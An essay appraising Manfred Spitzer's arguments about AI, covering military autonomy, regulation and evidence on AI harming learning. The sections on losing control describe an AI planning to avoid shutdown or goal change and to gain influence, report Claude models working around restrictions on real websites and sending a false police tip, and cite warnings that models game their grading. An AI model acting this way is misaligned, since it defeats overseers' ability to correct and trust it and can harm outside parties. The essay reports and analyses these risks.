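Armies have the strongest reasons to ignore Wachter's advice. If human supervision slows an army down and the enemy does without it, the army has a reason to give up supervision. Spitzer was interested in this before ChatGPT existed. His sources for an earlier editorial in *Digital, automatisch* (Spitzer, 2021) include reports that drones may have attacked people fully autonomously for the first time, that drone swarms are becoming too fast for humans to fight, and that military robots perform worse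 when people keep interrupting them.

The eleventh chapter of the 2023 book, "The military dimension of AI" (translated), goes from DeepMind's game-playing network MuZero to an AI co-pilot, drone swarms and the US military research agency DARPA. It has a section on the basic problem of autonomous systems in the military. A section called "The risk remains" follows one called "Reducing risks", so Spitzer evidently does not think careful engineering can remove the risk. Investment in defence technology has continued since the book appeared. Chatham House reports that, by some estimates, defence start-ups in the US and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024.

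AI could also influence a decision to launch nuclear weapons without controlling the launch itself, for example by assessing whether a radar signal is an incoming missile. The German AI researcher Karl Hans Bläsius warns of accidental nuclear war in a 2026 book. Marischka (2026), in *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*, quotes his argument that an event whose probability always stays above zero is certain to happen eventually.

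That is true only if the probability does not shrink too quickly. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one such war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and it approaches certainty over time. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, it never reaches zero, but the chance of a war ever happening stays below 2%. The long-run chance of war therefore depends on whether governments keep reducing the risk, which a single instruction to engineers won't do.

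Spitzer wants regulation, but he says little about its form. He agrees with Bremmer and Suleyman that governments should neither stifle AI nor leave it unregulated. Bremmer and Suleyman also propose a scientific panel like the one on climate change, an arrangement between the US and China modelled on arms control, and a board that responds to crises as financial regulators do. They would require developers to prove that their systems are safe. Spitzer repeats the comparisons with climate change, disarmament and finance, but he does not mention the proposed institutions or the requirement to prove safety.

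The book's last chapter moves from AI's uses in the climate crisis to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and ends with a section headed "Regulation: Prinzip Verantwortung" ("the principle of responsibility"). The German phrase comes from the title of a 1979 book by the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that when a technology could endanger humanity's future, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. Jonas's rule does not fit easily with worrying less about AI itself. Spitzer reports that 36% of researchers in language processing thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war this century, which he admits is disturbing. By Jonas's rule, that forecast should carry a lot of weight, whoever or whatever causes the catastrophe.

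### Losing control

AI safety researchers distinguish misuse, where people cause harm by using AI for bad or careless ends, from loss of control, where AI systems cause harm by pursuing aims their makers did not intend and cannot correct. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses fraud, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under misuse. It treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Its third category is risks to society, such as effects on jobs.

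Spitzer's concerns fall into the first and third groups, and many safety researchers would share his worry about dependence on a few companies and his wish for regulation. He says much less about systems that act against their makers' intentions. Bremmer and Suleyman mention the danger, which they call speculative, that AI might direct and improve itself beyond human control, but Spitzer leaves this out of his summary. The survey he cites asked about decisions made by AI systems, which are different from what people do with those systems. In the first chapter of his book, an AI takeover of the world appears only in a story that ChatGPT wrote on request.

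The case for taking loss of control seriously does not depend on AI being malicious or conscious. In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, an interview with Reinhard Heil published in 2024, Karl von Wendt, a German novelist with a doctorate on AI, compares the problem to having a house built. You may fail to tell the builder exactly what you want, the builder may want to do as little as possible for the money, and the defects may appear only years later. Von Wendt thinks all three problems are worse with AI, because we understand it less well than people and cannot take it to court.

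He adds that an AI that can plan will find certain steps useful for almost any goal. It will plan to avoid being switched off or given a different goal, since either would keep it from reaching its current one, and it will also plan to gain influence. He illustrates the difficulty of setting the right goal with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Spitzer's book also includes the apprentice, in "Fascination and fear" (translated), a chapter on the history of automata.

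Von Wendt makes an exception for specialised systems. Someone could misuse AlphaFold to develop a biological weapon, but he sees no danger that it will ever form such plans itself and escape control. He worries about general systems that can solve almost any problem and plan far ahead, and he said that GPT-4 was not yet an agent of this kind. This helps to explain Spitzer's position, because Spitzer's best examples of AI outperforming people are specialised networks, and with those it makes sense to worry mainly about the users. That was also a reasonable view of chatbots in 2023.

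Other researchers in the German-speaking world also had doubts about loss of control. At a briefing that December, documented in Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), Kristian Kersting of Darmstadt did not expect AI with general human abilities in the foreseeable future. The ethicist Jessica Heesen described OpenAI's work on "alignment", or making AI follow human values, as something close to a marketing gag, and asked why a superintelligence should be malicious. Von Wendt's argument does not require it to be. Holger Hoos of Aachen agreed that such AI was a long way off, but wanted to ban research aimed at creating it because he thought society was not ready to handle it responsibly. Hoos's reason, like Spitzer's, is about people, and it made him worry more about the technology.

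### When models act on their own

By 2026 companies were letting general models act with little supervision. Anthropic (9 October 2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune (October 2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that in July one version, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

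Spitzer could answer that people are responsible because they chose to deploy these systems, and that seems right. Anthropic's staff gave Claude its tasks and connected it to the internet. After the incidents, they cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations, which more or less follows Wachter's advice, though late. But according to a commentary in UnHerd (2026), it may be less clear who should be taken to court when an AI system hacks an institution because that is the easiest way to finish a task.

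Responsibility is only part of the problem, though. If the brakes of a new car fail, the manufacturer is responsible, but that is no reason to worry less about brakes than about drivers. To prevent the false tip, people at Anthropic needed a model that stops at a restriction and a way to notice sooner when it doesn't, rather than better intentions.

The incidents fall well short of loss of control, because Anthropic could correct the behaviour and judged the impact minimal. But Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the training from human ratings that Spitzer describes in his account of ChatGPT, told an audience in Toronto in November that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores whether or not they have helped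 anyone, and that they are learning to game the grading, like von Wendt's builder who gets paid for a house that only looks sound.

The three-year forecast is one expert's judgement, and others expect much slower development. But researchers can already test whether models game their grading, and a model can learn to do so even if all its users mean well. Spitzer could reply that people decide whether to train and release such models. That is less reassuring given his own account of the rivalry between companies and between states, since he does not expect them to stop. Even people willing to stop would need to know which models are dangerous, and they can't find that out by studying the users.

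## Loss of human competence, and how critics judge his evidence

Spitzer's fourth claim is that people who let AI think for them lose the ability to think for themselves, or never acquire it. Psychologists call this habit of handing mental work to a tool cognitive offloading. The harm can occur without bad intentions, and even if every answer the machine gives is correct.

### The argument against AI in schools

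In *KI in der Schule* ("AI in schools"), Spitzer (2025) argues that the brain always processes information and learns it at the same time, because connections between nerve cells grow with use and shrink without it. He calls this a fact known for decades rather than a theory. He concludes that when AI takes over the processing, its user does not learn. Science educators hold a milder version of this view. The overarching principle in *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* is that learning requires effort and engagement, which students can easily bypass with AI.

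Spitzer compares AI in the classroom to cars in sports lessons. Nobody "integrates" cars into sport, he writes, because they save us movement, and moving less makes us less healthy. He regards writing as exercise of the same kind. Turning a thought in one's head into a thought on paper is hard, he says, so older pupils in particular need to write a lot.

The car comparison suits a pupil who has a chatbot write an essay. It works much less well when the chatbot asks the pupil why an answer is wrong, since the chatbot is then more like a coach. The argument about the brain has the same gap, because a pupil who hands one mental task to AI may do nothing instead, or may do another task and learn from that.

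Spitzer mainly criticizes a 2023 paper by the commission that advises Germany's education ministers. The commission wanted schools to largely avoid language models in the early years and to consider using them regularly as a writing aid from the eighth grade. Spitzer complains that the commission gave no reasons for any of the three benefits it expected.

The first was cognitive activation, getting pupils to think actively about the material. Spitzer answers that a pupil who has ChatGPT produce a text does the exact opposite, because the pupil has outsourced the thinking and the writing. The second was elaboration, developing ideas further in discussion. Against this he cites the commission's own admissions that the models invent facts, reproduce prejudices, and lack information about the individual learner and the aims of the curriculum. He adds that pupils are not being creative when the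 AI is. The third was collaboration. He replies that smartphones have isolated young people, and that an AI "learning companion" replaces a human one, the teacher.

His first answer is strong if pupils use AI as a ghostwriter. The second describes the chatbots of 2023, and developers can now give a model the curriculum and a list of typical mistakes. In the third, he extrapolates from phones to chatbots. He makes a similar leap when he cites Beland and Murphy's study of mobile phones in schools to support his claim that digital media in lessons harm weak pupils most.

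### The three studies he cites

Spitzer concedes that researchers have published very little on AI and education, and discusses three studies. Michael Gerlich of the Swiss Business School surveyed and interviewed 666 people of various ages, and found that frequent AI users did worse at critical thinking. This correlation could arise because using AI weakens critical thinking, or because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more.

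A team from Munich and Augsburg randomly assigned 91 students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google and then make a recommendation. The ChatGPT group found the task less taxing and gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. In the third study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), researchers recorded brain activity as participants wrote essays with GPT-4o, with a search engine or with no aid. Connectivity between brain regions was most extensive in the unaided group and least extensive in the GPT-4o group. When asked afterwards, 83.3% of the unaided group could quote from the essay they had just written, but nobody in the GPT-4o group could.

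Spitzer concludes that AI leads to shallower thinking and less learning. The experiments support the claim about shallower thinking but offer little evidence about learning, because none of the three studies took place in a school, and someone who can't quote an essay that a machine largely wrote may still have learned something about its subject. Spitzer himself admits that the MIT study was small and still under review. He then argues that it certainly does not prove AI useful in schools, which is true, but the study doesn't prove AI harmful either.

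### What pupils can do once the AI is gone

A better test is to let people practise with AI, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports such a test with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised and sat an exam without any aids. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had the same model, but it was instructed to give hints without the answer and was supplied with correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

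| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor version | 64 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. So teachers can tell very little about what pupils have learned from the work they do with AI, as Spitzer would expect. The pupils who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others.

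According to the preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the chatbot answered correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" But after comparing problems on which it erred often with those on which it erred rarely, they concluded that its errors were not the main cause of the damage. In their view, pupils had used it as a crutch. If they are right, the far more accurate models of 2026 could do the same harm.

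This is stronger evidence for Spitzer than any of his three studies, and he does not mention it, although the preprint had been public since July 2024. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, lists its limits: it covered one school and one subject, measured only short-term results, and took place when chatbots were still new.

Studies of adults have found similar effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but without it they did worse and gave up more readily. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) describes an experiment that varied what it cost participants to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. The less it cost,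 the more often they asked, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Because weaker solvers may ask more often, the researchers also estimated each person's ability before and after. Those who had done more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

### Tutor or ghostwriter

The Turkish experiment also shows that using AI does not in itself cause the harm, since both chatbots used the same model. But the tutor version only prevented the damage, and Spitzer could reasonably ask why a school should buy something that leaves exam results unchanged.

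Some trials now report gains. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a team from Google and the maths platform Eedi describe a trial with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform supplied a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with Google's LearnLM model, with a human tutor checking each of the model's messages before it was sent. Pupils then answered the first question on the next topic correctly 56.2% of the time after a hint, 60.7% after a human tutor and 66.2% after LearnLM. LearnLM's advantage over hints is clear, but its advantage over human tutors could be due to chance, as the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

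The companies were testing their own product, and the pupils never dealt with the AI unsupervised. The tutors approved 76.4% of its messages with little or no change. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupils had lost patience. This persistence apparently made it both a good tutor and an annoying one, which fits Spitzer's remark that pupils, like everyone else, want the greatest result for the least effort.

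*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) compared an AI tutor with a class in which students solved problems together, in a Harvard physics course with 194 students. KQED reports that the researchers had instructed the tutor to encourage students to try for themselves before it revealed an answer. Spitzer's editorial leaves this trial out too. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors worked from only two prompts, chose what to teach and wrote their own exercises. Students preparing for the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools, gained about as much from them as from human tutors.

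All these systems had instructions to teach, but Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested ordinary chatbots in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead, and the essays it wrote without AI were also better.

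Spitzer's reasoning implies that these students should have learned less, because AI did some of their writing. But they spent the same total time on the task and used more of it for reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes classified the AI users from their chat logs: 61% worked with the chatbot, mostly to have things explained, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Those who had it do the work handed in better essays on the day, but this advantage was gone a week later. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison between these groups is weaker evidence than the main result.

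Spitzer's best reply is that pupils left to themselves will let AI do their work for them. He quotes Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University, whose office had hoped, wrongly, that encouraging students to test themselves with ChatGPT would put them off lazy uses. The Turkish pupils' favourite question also supports Spitzer's reply. The Middlebury figures do not, but those students had put their phones away, proctors were watching them, and their pay depended on how well they did. None of this is true of homework. In a British survey Spitzer cites, 92% of 1,041 undergraduates used AI, and just under 20% had put its text directly into their work.

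To prevent cheating, Spitzer recommends essays written by hand in the classroom and more oral exams. This would stop students from having AI write their essays while still allowing its use as a supervised tutor. He nevertheless concludes that schools must not use AI at all, though they should discuss it and prevent its misuse. The evidence for banning unsupervised chatbots during practice is much stronger than for a total ban.

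### Why experts may use it

Spitzer welcomes AI as a tool for experts but rejects it for learners because, as he told Moroder, people have to think to learn to think, just as they have to play the violin to learn it. In the same interview he argued that there is no general "media competence" for telling true from false. This takes knowledge of the subject, so an expert can check a machine's answer but a learner cannot.

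Experiments with software engineers suggest that AI's effect on competence depends on the task as much as on the person. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic gave 52 professional engineers a basic programming task that required them to learn something new. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

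Spitzer's premise that connections in the brain shrink without use also casts doubt on the exception he makes for experts. If the premise is right, an expert who stops doing a task should gradually get worse at it.

A study of doctors in Poland seems to confirm this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths. They counted only procedures done without the software. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. The Hospitalist reports that the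 fall occurred at all four centres but varied greatly in size.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same effect in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were no better after its removal than at the start. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results do not come from rival research groups.

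The Norwegian results are compatible with a small loss among experienced doctors but hardly with one as large as the Polish estimate, though the two teams counted different growths. The Polish doctors also still had the software on some days. Budzyń's team suggested that clinicians used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, but a doctor who pays less attention has not necessarily lost any skill. The less experienced Norwegians may matter more for Spitzer's argument about learners, because they found polyps with AI's help but apparently learned nothing lasting from it.

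### Digital dementia and falling IQ

Spitzer uses the concept of digital dementia to link school learning to old age. The South Korean doctors who coined the term were describing young adults with poor memory and concentration and flattened emotions, which they attributed to heavy use of digital devices. Spitzer told Moroder that dementia is a mental descent, which takes longer the higher one starts. In his comparison, someone walking down a sand dune soon reaches sea level, but someone descending Mount Everest can walk for a long time and still be high up. In South Tyrol he called the starting height the *Fallhöhe*, the height from which one falls, and according to stol.it he described all learning, especially at school, as a way of preventing dementia.

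The second idea is that digital media raise the risk of dementia indirectly, because they leave people less educated at 20 and less educated people have a higher risk. The link between education and dementia is well established, and researchers explain it in a similar way, by a "cognitive reserve" that delays symptoms. The first step is the weak one, because it depends on how much digital media reduce education overall. Nobody who grew up with a smartphone has yet reached old age, so researchers can't observe the outcome directly.

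*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, by Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025), combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 adults with an average age of about 69. Those who used digital technology, which they had taken up as adults, had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. Cognitive decline may explain part of this difference, since people whose memory is failing tend to give up their devices. The result counts against the idea that screens dull the mind of anyone who uses them, but it does not test Spitzer's argument about starting height, which is about children.

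Stol.it reports that in the same talk, Spitzer called it proven that IQ is falling in highly developed countries. This is true of some countries and periods. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found falling scores among Norwegian conscripts born after about 1975, even when they compared brothers, which points to environmental causes. But conscripts take the test at about 18, so the decline began in the 1990s, before smartphones and long before ChatGPT. Digital media might have contributed later, but the decline alone isn't evidence that they did.

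Psychologists disputed Spitzer's evidence on digital media well before he applied it to AI. In a 2014 paper in the journal *Psychologische Rundschau*, Markus Appel and Constanze Schreiner compared popular claims about the internet, many of them from *Digitale Demenz*, with meta-analyses. They found little support for most of the claims, including that internet use reduces contact with other people and that teaching with computers does not work. Spitzer replied in the same journal in 2015, and Appel and Schreiner answered with an article whose title included the phrase "problematic fallacies" (translated).

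Spitzer's argument about AI builds on the claim disputed in that exchange, though the exchange was not about AI and does not refute his views on chatbots. In the 2025 editorial he writes that we have long known that computers and other digital media harm learning, and that AI seems to increase the effect. A reader who sides with Appel and Schreiner will have to judge the AI studies without assuming that earlier harm.

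### How people received the AI book and talks

Many reviewers attacked *Digitale Demenz*, but named reviews of the 2023 AI book, favourable or critical, are hard to find. Reactions to Spitzer's talks are easier to trace. The stol.it reporter found the South Tyrol talk very impressive and recorded no objections. Christoph von der Malsburg disagreed with Spitzer at Nuremberg about what counts as intelligence, not about schools.

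In August 2025 Spitzer spoke at a schools conference in Dresden organised by Saxony's education minister. He writes in his editorial that every other speaker saw the future in more digital media, and above all in AI, that none of them presented any data, and that this seemed to bother nobody. The editorial contains no reply from the other speakers.

He also quotes an email from a 17-year-old pupil in Pforzheim whose class routinely uses ChatGPT. The pupil reports thinking less well and doing assignments half-heartedly because the AI will do them anyway, and tells Spitzer that he is absolutely right. Spitzer says he gets emails like this almost every day, though pupils who are happy with ChatGPT have less reason to write to him.
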